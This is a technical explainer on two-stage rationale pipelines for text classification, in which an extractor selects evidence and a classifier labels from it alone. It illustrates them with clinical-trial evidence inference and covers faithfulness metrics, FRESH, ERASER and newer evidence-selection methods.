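# Two-stage rationale pipelines: extracting the evidence, then classifying from it alone

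## What a two-stage rationale pipeline is

A two-stage rationale pipeline is a text classifier made of two separate models. The first, the extractor, selects a small part of a document, often a sentence or two. The second, the classifier, assigns a label from that part alone. The selected part is called the rationale, and the system shows it to the user as the explanation of the label. This design is appealing because the classifier receives nothing else from the document, so the explanation cannot omit a passage the classifier relied on. Researchers in natural language processing developed the design between about 2016 and 2020, largely for tasks where the text is long and the evidence is short, such as fact-checking, reading comprehension, and analyzing clinical trial reports and product reviews.

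### One trial, one query, one sentence

*Liraglutide, a once-daily human GLP-1 analogue, added to a sulphonylurea* (Marre, Shaw and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of 1,041 adults with type 2 diabetes. All of them took glimepiride, a glucose-lowering drug, and for 26 weeks each also received liraglutide at one of three doses, rosiglitazone (another diabetes drug), or a placebo. The report covers blood sugar, body weight, blood pressure, side effects and much else. Suppose a doctor wants to know only whether liraglutide at 1.8 mg, compared with rosiglitazone, changed the ratio of proinsulin to insulin, an index of how well the pancreas is working. The answer is in one sentence, which states that reductions in the ratio "were greater" with liraglutide at 1.2 and 1.8 mg than with rosiglitazone or placebo.

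In *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) turned questions of this kind into a task called evidence inference, with this trial as one of their examples. A system receives the full text of a trial report and a query naming an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. It must label the intervention's effect on the outcome, relative to the comparator, as "significantly increased", "significantly decreased" or "no significant difference". The correct label for the doctor's question is "significantly decreased".

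Reports in their collection average about 4,200 words and queries about 13. Medical doctors wrote 10,137 queries on 2,419 reports, answered them and marked the snippet that supports each answer. The marked snippet was in the abstract only 40.5% of the time, so a system given only the abstracts would miss it more than half the time.

A pipeline divides the work between an extractor and a classifier. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the extractor scores every sentence of the report for the query and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. The classifier then uses that sentence and the query to choose among the three labels.

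The classifier needs the query even when it has the right sentence, because the same sentence can support different labels depending on the comparator. In the next sentence of the trial report, for example, HOMA-B, another index of pancreatic function, rose significantly more with 1.8 mg of liraglutide than with rosiglitazone (P < 0.05), but not significantly more than with placebo (P = 0.051). The sentence after that reports no significant differences between treatments in HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance. These two sentences and the one before them therefore support all three labels for the same pair of drugs. This is normal for trial reports. Lehman and colleagues found that 67% of the articles in their collection came with at least two queries whose labels differ.

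### Notation

Let x be the text, cut into n units, which may be words or sentences. The extractor m_s produces a mask h, a list of n zeros and ones that records which units it selected. The classifier m_p produces the prediction from the selected units:

h = m_s(x)

m(x) = m_p(h ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit, so a unit with a 1 is kept and a unit with a 0 is removed. If there is a query q, both models receive it, and the formulas become h = m_s(x, q) and m(x, q) = m_p(h ⊙ x, q). The extractor selects only from the text x, so the classifier always gets the whole query. If the text were only the three sentences on pancreatic function and insulin resistance, the mask would be (1, 0, 0) for the proinsulin query and (0, 0, 1) for the HOMA-IR query.

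This notation comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls the two parts selector and predictor. Other papers use other names, and "encoder" means the second model in some of the founding work but the first model in some other papers. Jacovi and Goldberg object to the word "rationale" because it suggests a human-like intent behind the selection that the model may not have. They prefer "highlight". "Rationale" is still the common term, and here it means only the selected text. A human rationale is the text that an annotator marked as the evidence.

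These systems use hard selection, which removes unselected text before the classifier runs. Soft selection only gives less relevant text a low weight, so some of its information still reaches the classifier.

### Faithful and plausible

The terms "faithful" and "plausible" recur throughout this literature and are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two, since an explanation can have either property without the other.

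In the liraglutide case, suppose a single model reads the whole report and answers "significantly decreased" because liraglutide comes out ahead on most of the measures in it. A second component then finds and displays the proinsulin sentence. Any doctor would accept this explanation, but it would misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Now suppose a pipeline's extractor passes on only a sentence about nausea, and the classifier still answers "significantly decreased". This explanation is faithful in the sense that the sentence was all the report text the classifier had. It is also absurd, so the doctor can see that the label deserves no trust.

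A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, though many evaluations ignore this. People who compare an extract with what they would have marked are measuring plausibility, even if they are experts.

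According to Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution, researchers accept an extracted highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the only input to the predictor. A pipeline with hard selection meets this criterion by construction, but its extractor still receives the whole text, which leaves open how much the criterion is worth.

The usual alternative is a heatmap. A single model reads the entire document, and a scoring method colours each word by its supposed importance. The scores may be attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each position in the text, or gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) explains that in a modern language model, the internal representation at one word may carry information from every other word in the text.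 A high score at "proinsulin" therefore applies to an unknown mixture of information, and it is misleading to assign it to that word alone.

The scores can also be very spread out. In experiments by Lehman and colleagues, even attention trained on the doctors' markings put less than 14% of its total weight on the marked evidence. With hard selection, the classifier gives no weight to anything outside the rationale.

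### Two measures: sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For a model that takes in everything, faithfulness is something to test, and the standard tests work by deletion. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, gave them the form that most later papers use. Let r be the rationale, and let j be the label that the model predicts from the full text, with probability m(x)_j. Sufficiency compares the full text with the rationale alone:

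sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "significantly decreased" a probability of 0.90 on the full trial report and 0.84 on the proinsulin sentence alone. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. A low score is good because it means the rationale supports the prediction almost as well as the whole report does. A negative score means the model gave the prediction a higher probability with the rationale alone.

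Comprehensiveness compares the full text with what is left after deletion of the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

If removing the sentence lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.55. A high score is better here because it indicates that the prediction depended on the deleted text. A score near zero means that the model gives almost the same probability without the text, and a negative score means that the probability rises when the supposed evidence is removed.

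An extract can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Marre and colleagues report the proinsulin result in a sentence and again in a table, where the difference from rosiglitazone is −0.05 with a confidence interval from −0.10 to −0.01. A model able to use the table might stay at 0.88 after the sentence is removed, which would give a comprehensiveness of only 0.02. The sentence would still be sufficient, and the model might well have used it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace deletion tests of this kind to the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently, which they decline to endorse. Duplicated evidence violates that assumption.

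Both formulas also require a single model that can process the full text, the extract and the remainder. A pipeline's classifier has trained only on extracts, so its probability for a full report of 4,200 words means little. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues computed the two measures only for models that give soft scores. For models with hard selection, they reported agreement with human rationales instead, because they considered such models faithful already.

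### From highlighted reviews to separate stages

Rationales were used in text classification before two-stage pipelines existed. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the phrases that justified calling a movie review positive or negative. They wanted to learn better from fewer examples, not to explain predictions. For each review, they made "contrast" copies with a highlighted phrase deleted, then trained a linear support vector machine to be less sure of its answer on the copy than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Comprehensiveness derives from this idea, but is used for evaluation instead of training.

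The classifier still worked from the full review. When Zaidan and colleagues trained one on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than an ordinary classifier, and even worse than one trained on reviews with the highlights removed. This was an early hint that the unhighlighted text is also useful for classification, though it wasn't a fair test of a pipeline because the test reviews were left whole.

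Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the split into a model that selects and a model that predicts from the selection. They had no human rationales to train on. Their data were beer reviews with star ratings for appearance, smell and so on, and the system had to discover for itself that "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" was the evidence for the appearance rating. They did this by joint training: both models learn together from the final label. For a rating y, the cost of choosing mask h is

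cost(h) = ‖m_p(h ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ h_t + λ₂ Σ |h_t − h_{t−1}|

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises each selected word, which keeps the rationale short. The third penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

Minimising this cost is hard, and the reason lies in the mask. Neural networks learn by small adjustments: nudge a parameter, see how the error changes, move the parameter the better way. But a word is either in the rationale or out of it. A small nudge to the extractor usually leaves the selection, and hence the error, exactly as it was. Lei and colleagues therefore let the extractor output a probability for each possible mask and minimised the expected cost over all of them. A review of average length, 145 words, has 2 to the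 power of 145 possible masks, more than 10^43, so nobody can compute that expectation directly. They instead sampled a few masks and estimated the gradient from

cost(h) · ∂ log p(h | x) / ∂θ

where p(h | x) is the probability of the sampled mask and θ stands for the extractor's parameters. In effect, training pushes down the probability of costly masks harder than that of cheap ones. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, under the name REINFORCE.

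A few samples from such a large set give a noisy estimate. Each sample also yields only one loss for the whole mask, which doesn't show which word was a bad choice, and because the classifier is still training, the loss for a given mask changes from step to step. Jain and colleagues report that results vary widely between runs and are highly sensitive to settings such as λ₁ and λ₂. A later workaround, the reparameterization trick, rewrites the sampling so that gradients can pass through it, but they consider that it complicates training in its own way. When DeYoung and colleagues ran the method without human rationales for *ERASER*, training degenerated on two of the seven datasets, and the selected text had no overlap with what annotators had marked.

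Training the two models separately avoids these problems. In *Explainable Information Retrieval*, Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) credit the first such pipeline to Lehman and colleagues, who built it as one of several baselines for evidence inference, though it was not the most accurate. Anand and colleagues use "pipeline" only for separately trained models and call jointly trained ones end-to-end. With the doctors' markings, the extractor can be trained by ordinary supervised learning to decide whether a sentence contains evidence for a query. The classifier is trained to predict the label from the evidence it is given. Each model has its own targets and its own error to reduce, so no gradient has to pass through the discrete choice of evidence.

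Separating the two stages was meant to have benefits beyond easier training. The classifier can be as complex as its designer likes, because the argument for faithfulness depends only on its input. A person can even take its place and label documents from the extracts. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that developers can also distinguish errors where the system picked the wrong text from errors where it drew the wrong conclusion from the right text, which need different fixes.

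Training the extractor this way required someone to mark the evidence, which for trial reports meant paying doctors. Jain and colleagues removed that requirement in 2020 with a system called FRESH, which takes the extractor's training targets from the importance scores of a third model. But FRESH still trains the extractor and classifier separately, so the classifier's errors never reach the extractor. An extractor that keeps choosing sentences the classifier can't use therefore gets no signal to choose differently.

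## How the extractor is trained

The extractor receives no error signal from the classifier, so it needs its own training targets, which list the units that count as evidence in each training text. These lists come from either human annotators or another model.

### Learning from human rationales

*Evidence Inference 2.0* describes the simplest version of the training procedure. Doctors mark spans of text but the extractor scores sentences, so DeYoung and colleagues first split each trial report into sentences with a program, then used the sentences that contained marked evidence as positive examples. Each label applies to a sentence paired with a query, so the proinsulin sentence in the liraglutide report is a positive example for the proinsulin query and a negative one for the HOMA-IR query.

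Nearly all the sentences in a document are negatives, meaning they contain no evidence. Trial reports in *ERASER* average 156 sentences. If only one of them holds the evidence, an extractor that rejects every sentence is right 99.4% of the time but finds no evidence. The usual remedy is to train on all the positives but only a small random sample of the negatives. For *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues drew a new sample in each epoch (one pass through the training data), so that training gradually covered more of each report.

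The extractor in *Evidence Inference 2.0* is Biomed RoBERTa, a language model already trained on scientific text, with one added layer that outputs the probability that a given sentence is evidence. Training adjusts the whole model, not just the added layer. At test time, the extractor scores every sentence rather than a sample, and it reads each one together with the query. It does far worse without the query.

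Each score therefore depends only on one sentence and the query, and the other sentences affect only whether that sentence ranks first. This makes long documents manageable, because BERT, the family of language models behind most of these systems, accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the trial reports in *ERASER* average about 4,760. However, the extractor can't use context from the rest of the report when it scores a sentence. If a sentence says only that the ratio fell further "in group B", the extractor cannot determine which drug group B took.

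DeYoung and colleagues varied the number of negatives per positive and measured how often the top-scoring sentence was one that a doctor had marked:

| Negatives per positive | AUROC, full reports | Top sentence correct, full reports | Top sentence correct, abstracts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 68.2% | 64.7% |
| 2 | 0.972 | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| 4 | 0.972 | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| 8 | 0.961 | 49.2% | 65.6% |
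| 16 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 67.3% |

Two to four negatives gave the best final labels on full reports, and sixteen gave the best on abstracts, where the number of negatives hardly affects the extractor's own accuracy. The collapse at sixteen on full reports probably isn't a general rule. The AUROC of 0.590 there is close to the 0.5 of a coin flip, which looks more like a failed training run than a gradual loss of quality. With SciBERT, another model trained on scientific text, and the earlier version of the dataset, an extractor trained with sixteen negatives still found the right sentence 59.3% of the time.

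AUROC is the chance that a random evidence sentence outscores a random non-evidence sentence. The table shows that it is a poor measure of a pipeline that passes on only one sentence. Going from four to eight negatives lowers AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.961, but the share of correct top sentences falls by 18 points. With 155 competing sentences, even an AUROC of 0.972 means that about four wrong sentences outrank the right one on average. The right sentence still ranks first in most reports, so that average must come from a minority of reports where it ranks far down.

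The sampled training set also distorts the extractor's probabilities. With two negatives per positive, a third of the training examples are evidence, but in a real report only about 1 in 156 sentences is. Suppose the extractor gives a sentence a probability of 0.9, which is accurate for the training mix. The odds are 9 to 1. Relative to other sentences, evidence is 77.5 times rarer in the report, so the true odds are 9/77.5, or about 0.12, and the true probability is about 10%. The same correction applies to every sentence, so it doesn't change their order, which is all the pipeline uses. DeYoung and colleagues say this is probably why a few negatives are enough, since the extractor has to discriminate between sentences but doesn't need calibrated scores.

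In principle, training with few negatives can leave out the hard ones. Most random sentences are easy to reject, since a paragraph on recruitment looks nothing like a result. For the proinsulin query, the sentence most easily mistaken for evidence is the nearby one on HOMA-IR. The chance of drawing it within ten epochs is about 12% with two fresh negatives per epoch and about 66% with sixteen. On full reports, the larger sample didn't teach the extractor finer distinctions, although one would expect it to.

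On full reports, the trained extractor found evidence about equally well for all three labels. It identified the right sentence for 66.7% of significant decreases, 67.4% of null results and 65.2% of significant increases. On abstracts, its accuracy varied more, from 72.8% for decreases to 57.3% for increases.

### Learning without human rationales

Most text collections have labels but no marked evidence, so they lack targets for training the extractor. The FRESH system of Jain and colleagues gets these targets from a third model, the support model, which is an ordinary classifier trained to predict the label from the full text. FRESH discards this model's predictions and uses a simple rule to convert its importance scores into a mask.

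Jain and colleagues tried two ways of scoring words. The first uses attention. BERT predicts the label from its internal representation of a special position at the start of the input, and a word's score is the attention weight from that position to the word in the second-to-last layer. They averaged the score over the sets of attention weights that the model computes in parallel, and where the model had split a long word, they added up the scores of its pieces. The second score is the gradient at each word. Attention usually led to better final labels, but gradients did better for reading comprehension.

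There are also two rules for turning scores into a mask. The top-k rule keeps the k words with the highest scores, wherever they stand. The contiguous rule keeps the span of k neighbouring words with the highest total. Take a ten-word review, "The plot drags but the acting is superb and moving", with invented scores and k = 3:

| Word | Score | Top-k mask | Contiguous mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
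| plot | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| drags | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
| but | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| acting | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| and | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| moving | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |

The top-k rationale is "drags superb moving", with a total score of 0.63. The contiguous rule selects the highest-scoring of eight three-word spans, which is "superb and moving" with 0.45, just ahead of "acting is superb" with 0.42. This span includes "and", which has almost no score, and leaves out "drags", the only complaint in the review. If a classifier were trained on contiguous rationales, its input for this review would not include the complaint.

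Heatmaps of attention or gradients are unreliable explanations of a model's predictions, but FRESH can use these scores because it doesn't use them to explain the support model. The user sees the label from the classifier, which received only "superb and moving", even if "superb" had a high attention weight without affecting the support model's prediction. Poor scores produce poor rationales and reduce accuracy, but they don't let unselected text into the classifier. However, the support model has learned to predict the label from the full text, so the choice of words based on its scores may reveal that label.

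Jain and colleagues also trained a tagger, a model that decides whether to keep each word, on these masks as if a person had marked the words. It did no better than applying the rules directly, because the support model can score a new text as easily as a training text, so a tagger that imitates its scores adds little. A tagger is still useful when some human rationales are available, because it can learn from both kinds of target. When Jain and colleagues added human rationales to the training, the final labels improved slightly on evidence inference and not at all on MultiRC, a set of reading comprehension questions.

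### Words or sentences, and how many

The method for trial reports selects one whole sentence and FRESH selects a fixed number of words, but either could have used a different unit or amount of text. These choices affect both what the classifier can learn and what the user reads.

Selecting single words keeps rationales short, but single words are the easiest unit to misread. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) point out that "good" means something else after "not", so the preceding word belongs in the rationale. They add that it belongs there even when it isn't "not", because a reader needs to see it to confirm that "good" isn't negated. Selecting whole sentences usually solves this problem, but also includes words that have nothing to do with the label.

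People also find contiguous text easier to read. Jain and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the readability of rationales from 1 to 5. On MultiRC, FRESH's contiguous rationales averaged 3.68 and its scattered ones 2.50. The gap was smaller on movie reviews, at 3.88 against 3.63. But random spans from the movie reviews scored 3.80, close to the 3.82 for human rationales, so people apparently find contiguous text readable whether or not it is evidence.

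Jain and colleagues set the rationale length k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text. This was 10% for abstracts of trial reports, 20% for MultiRC and 30% for movie reviews. For the other two datasets, which had no human rationales, they used 20%. So FRESH doesn't need marked evidence for training, but the rationale length was still based on human annotations in three of the five datasets.

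A fixed length does not adjust for whether a review has one telling phrase or ten. An alternative is to keep every unit whose score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. But a sentence extractor trained on two negatives per positive overstates the odds of evidence by a factor of about 77, so a threshold of 0.5 would let through many sentences that are very unlikely to be evidence. The threshold would have to be set using complete documents with their natural mix of sentences. Jain and colleagues tried applying the length budget across the whole dataset, so that some texts could have longer rationales than others, and it performed about the same as a fixed length per text. Letting the extractor learn the length is riskier. The two jointly trained systems in their comparison tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to impose the length k on those systems at test time.

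Passing on a single sentence works only if the evidence fits into one. In trial reports it mostly does. Only 13.6% of the spans that doctors marked for *Evidence Inference 2.0* ran beyond one sentence. MultiRC questions, however, are designed to need information from several. The extractor could pass on the three or five highest-scoring sentences instead, but scoring each sentence separately is a poor way to choose a set. If a report states its main result in both the abstract and the results section, both statements score highly, and the second takes up a place without adding anything. The sentence that identifies group B's drug may score low on its own, even though the result can't be understood without it.

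### Scoring the extractor

Researchers usually evaluate an extractor by comparing its selections with human rationales. Requiring an exact match is too strict, since one extra word rarely changes the meaning. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two less strict measures for *ERASER*, and later papers have kept them.

Token F1 compares individual words. Precision is the share of selected words that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the extractor selected, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The other measure, IoU F1, compares whole spans. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of words in both spans divided by the number of words in either. A selected span matches if its IoU with some marked span is above 0.5, and F1 then combines the share of selected spans that match with the share of marked spans found. For extractors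 that output only soft scores, DeYoung and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when marked words rank above unmarked ones and needs no cutoff.

Suppose the extractor selects a 40-word sentence and the doctor marked 30 of those words. The IoU is 30/40 = 0.75, which counts as a match, and token F1 is 0.86. If the doctor had marked only the 15 words that state the result, the IoU would be 15/40 = 0.375. The same correct sentence would then count as a miss, and token F1 would drop to 0.55.

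How the units line up therefore has a large effect on the scores. These are the results for DeYoung and colleagues' pipeline of two BERT models, with the agreement between individual annotators and the majority of annotators for comparison:

| Dataset | Sentences per text | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Annotators' token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 12 | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.871 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 15 | 0.416 | 0.412 | 0.749 |
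| Evidence inference | 156 | 0.455 | 0.468 | not measured |
| Movie reviews | 37 | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.799 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 175 | 0.052 | 0.134 | 0.617 |

The extractor scores very low on the last two datasets, largely because it selects only one sentence. In BoolQ, the marked passages average about 110 words and a sentence about 20. A sentence from the middle of the correct passage therefore has an IoU of roughly 20/110, or 0.18, which is too low to count as a match. In movie reviews, annotators marked about 31% of the text, while one sentence is less than 3% of it. Even a perfect choice of one sentence would have a token F1 of only about 0.16, and the pipeline got 0.145. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that the amount of text each model can select explains part of the difference between systems.

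Incomplete annotation causes a subtler error. A doctor who answers a query marks only enough evidence to justify the answer. For a sample of reports, DeYoung and colleagues paid medical professionals to mark all the evidence, which took an average of 31 minutes and cost $13 per document. The marked evidence makes up 4.5% of the text in this sample, with 5.0 passages per query, compared with 1.4% and 1.3 passages in the ordinary validation data. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different reports, but it suggests that ordinary annotation leaves out most of the usable evidence.

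An extractor scores zero when it selects an unmarked passage, even if that passage contains usable evidence. If it picked at random among five good passages of which 1.3 were marked, its measured accuracy would be about 27%. Its actual accuracy is around 70%, so it has also learned which kind of statement doctors prefer to mark. The 70% is also a lower bound on how often the selected sentence contains usable evidence, and these data don't show how much higher the true figure is.

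The same gaps in annotation affect training, because an evidence sentence that annotators left unmarked can be used as a negative. This is rare with random sampling. If about four of the 155 unmarked sentences are really evidence, fewer than 3% of negatives are mislabeled. A designer who instead chose the unmarked sentences that look most like evidence, to teach the extractor finer distinctions, would select mislabeled ones much more often.

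### Newer ways to choose the evidence

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use optimization or search instead of ranking units separately. The evidence that they would help a document pipeline is indirect, because two of the three methods covered here come from work on hospital data and computer logs, and the third was tested on movie reviews without a query.

Brinner and Zarrieß do not train an extractor. Their method, MaRC, takes a trained classifier and one text, and gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends the word with meaningless padding. It then adjusts these values by gradient descent to raise the classifier's score for the label on the kept words and lower it on the rest. One penalty keeps the mask small, and another favours similar values for neighbouring words, so the rationale tends to consist of phrases. A separate regression model predicts the rationale length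 for each text, so k is not fixed. On the movie reviews from *ERASER*, MaRC reached a token F1 of 0.473 against 0.436 for the best of the standard importance scores, and an IoU F1 of 0.163 against 0.125.

Since FRESH can use any importance scores, masks like MaRC's could serve as training targets for its extractor. However, MaRC takes two to three minutes per text with a BERT classifier, so a single machine would need more than a month to process MultiRC's roughly 24,000 training examples.

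A different approach addresses the problem of evidence that only works in combination. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, predict outcomes for intensive care patients from 24 hourly windows of vital signs and lab values and up to 20 chunks of radiology reports. A drop in blood oxygen means one thing alone and another beside a report of fluid in the lungs, so they score sets of units instead of single units. There are more than a million ways to choose five units from 44, too many to try for each patient. Their method uses beam search: it starts with an empty set, tries adding each available unit, keeps the eight best sets, and repeats. The score of a set E is

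score(E) = P(ŷ | E) + λ(1 − |p_full − p(E)|) − μ|E|

Here ŷ is the label that the model predicts from the full input, p_full is the probability of the outcome given the full input, p(E) is the probability given only the set E, and |E| is the number of units in the set. The first term rewards confidence in the full-input label, the second rewards staying close to the full-input probability, and the third penalizes each unit. At λ = 1, the setting in their experiments, evidence that raises the probability above the full-input value does not improve the objective, because the second term falls by as much as the first rises.

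With five units, the search predicted hospital deaths with an AUROC of 0.800, against 0.774 for taking the five units with the highest separate scores and 0.806 for the full input. Its average difference from the full-input probability was 0.040, about half the 0.081 for ranking by separate scores. When Nnamdi and colleagues kept the search but removed the second term, the AUROC fell to 0.774 and the difference rose to 0.080, almost the same as for ranking. The gain depends on giving the search a target probability, which only a model with access to the full input can supply. Tree-of-Evidence is therefore better understood as a way to explain a full-input model than as an extractor for a separate classifier. The radiology reports also contributed little, since vital signs and lab values alone reached an AUROC of 0.788.

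On the main dataset, the search ran out of steps without finding a satisfactory set for 30.2% of false alarms but only 7.2% of correct ones, so a failed search is some evidence that the prediction is wrong.

Testing many candidate selections takes a lot of compute when each test runs a large language model. *TEFM* (Hou, Sha and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier, called a surrogate, to imitate the large model's predictions, so the large model doesn't have to run while the extractor trains. The inputs are structured records, such as hospital admissions, which an encoder compresses into a few code tokens before they go to the language model. The extractor network learns to mask features of the record while keeping the encoder's representation close to the original, the surrogate's prediction the same, and the mask small. The surrogate resembles FRESH's support model, except that it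 is trained on the large model's predictions instead of the true labels.

When the extractor kept 5% of the features, the language model predicted patient deaths with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 70.5% for features chosen with SHAP, a standard importance score, and 82.1% for the complete record. The two methods were level at 20% and 25%. With 25% of the features, an extractor trained without the encoder term reached only 73.6%, compared with 81.3% for the full method. Preserving the small surrogate model's prediction evidently did not ensure that the extractor kept the features the large model needed.

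## How the classifier is trained, and how accurate the pipelines are

The classifier needs its own training examples, each with a rationale, the query if there is one, and the correct label. The labels come with the dataset. The rationales can be either the text that annotators marked or the text that the extractor selects. Either way, the training text differs somewhat from what the classifier receives in use.

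### Training on human rationales

For *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues trained both models of their BERT-to-BERT pipeline on the same marked evidence. They describe this as a type of teacher forcing, a technique for training recurrent networks. A recurrent network normally takes its own previous output as part of its next input. Under teacher forcing, it gets the correct output instead, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the example. Similarly, the pipeline's classifier trains on correct evidence even if the extractor is poor.

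This is convenient because the two models can train at the same time and the classifier's examples contain little noise. On new documents, however, the classifier gets whatever the extractor selects. On full trial reports, even the best extractor in *Evidence Inference 2.0* missed the marked evidence about 30% of the time, and many of the sentences it chose instead were probably unlike any in the classifier's training data.

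Suppose the extractor responds to the proinsulin query with a sentence about a different outcome, HOMA-IR, which reports no significant differences between treatments. Unless the designer deliberately mixed in sentences about the wrong outcome, every sentence in the classifier's training data concerned the outcome in the query, so training did little to teach it to check for a mismatch. It also has only three labels, none of which means "this sentence doesn't answer the question". It will probably answer "no significant difference" with confidence.

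### Training on the extractor's output

FRESH avoids this problem by training the classifier on extracted text. Jain and colleagues run the extractor over every training document, turning the dataset into pairs of rationale and label. The classifier trains on these pairs and never receives a human rationale or a full document. If the extractor often picks useless text, that text appears in training with every possible label, so the classifier can learn not to rely on it.

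However, an extractor may do better on its training documents than on new ones. In FRESH, the selection depends on the support model, which has already been trained on the labels of those documents. On MultiRC, this kind of full-text model scores only 0.68 on new questions but very likely does better on its training questions. The words it scores as important in a training text will therefore tend to fit the correct label, while those in a new text will more often fit a wrong one.

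Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extractor finds the decisive sentence in 95% of the training reports but in only 70% of new ones. Without that sentence, the classifier guesses among three labels. It is right about 97% of the time in training (0.95 + 0.05/3) and learns to be that confident, but it is right only 80% of the time on new reports (0.70 + 0.30/3).

Cross-fitting would remove this mismatch. The designer divides the training documents into, say, five groups, called folds. An extractor trained on four of the folds selects the rationales for the fifth, and the procedure repeats until every fold has rationales from an extractor that never trained on it. The classifier then trains on all of these rationales. The designer also trains a final extractor on the whole training set for use on new documents. With FRESH, the support model has to go through the same procedure, since it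 is the model that used the labels.

With cross-fitting, the extractor would still miss the decisive sentence in 30% of new reports, but the classifier would have trained on extracts with roughly that error rate. Its confidence would therefore better match its accuracy, and it could have learned from examples what a useless extract looks like. The error rates wouldn't match exactly, because each of the five extractors trains on only 80% of the data and is probably a little worse than the final one.

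All the queries about one document also have to be in the same fold. The 24,029 training examples in MultiRC come from only 400 passages. If questions about the same passage were in different folds, nearly every extractor would select evidence from passages it had already trained on.

Jain and colleagues do not describe any cross-fitting, and DeYoung and colleagues did not need it because their classifier trained on human rationales, so neither set of experiments shows how much it would help. Where human rationales are available, a designer can at least check for the problem by comparing how well the extractor agrees with them on training documents and on new ones.

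### FRESH against the full text

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH in 2020 with a BERT classifier that reads the full text, and with the joint model of Lei and colleagues, which they rebuilt with BERT. They measured macro F1, which is the F1 score for each label, averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The table gives the mean over several training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

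| Dataset | Average length | Text kept | Full text | FRESH, best variant | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of single sentences) | 17 words | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) |
| AGNews (topics of news items) | 30 words | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) |
| Evidence inference, abstracts only | 349 words | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) |
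| Movie reviews | 728 words | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) |
| MultiRC | 297 words | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |

FRESH loses 0.04 on average compared with the full text. This slightly understates the loss, because the average uses whichever of its four variants did best on each dataset. Using attention scores and the top-k rule on every dataset would give 0.81, 0.91, 0.66, 0.94 and 0.63, an average loss of 0.05.

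The largest loss is on SST, where 20% of the text is about three words. The classifier gets about 35 words of a trial abstract, 59 of a MultiRC passage and 218 of a movie review. The percentage of text kept is a poor guide to how hard the task is, because three words will often leave out a negation or half of a comparison, while 218 words of a movie review almost always contain several opinions.

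The near-perfect result on movie reviews is therefore weak evidence of good selection. Jain and colleagues also had crowdworkers label 100 texts from the rationales alone, with three people per text. On movie reviews, they were right 92% of the time with FRESH's contiguous rationales and 84% of the time with a random span of the same length. The test set is also small, with 199 reviews, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to about two reviews.

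The problem with MultiRC is different because even the full-text model scores only 0.68 on this true-or-false task, which leaves a pipeline little room to score lower. Crowdworkers reached 87% with human rationales but only 69% with FRESH's contiguous rationales, barely above the 65% they reached with random spans. The passages evidently contain evidence that people can use, but FRESH often doesn't select it.

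Jain and colleagues fixed the length of the joint model's rationales at test time, which complicates the comparison. If the model's extractor had been selecting everything during training, its classifier learned from whole texts and then had to label fragments, which is another mismatch between training and test text. FRESH's classifier was trained and tested on rationales of the same length. This difference may explain some of FRESH's advantage, although the inability to control rationale length is a real defect in a system.

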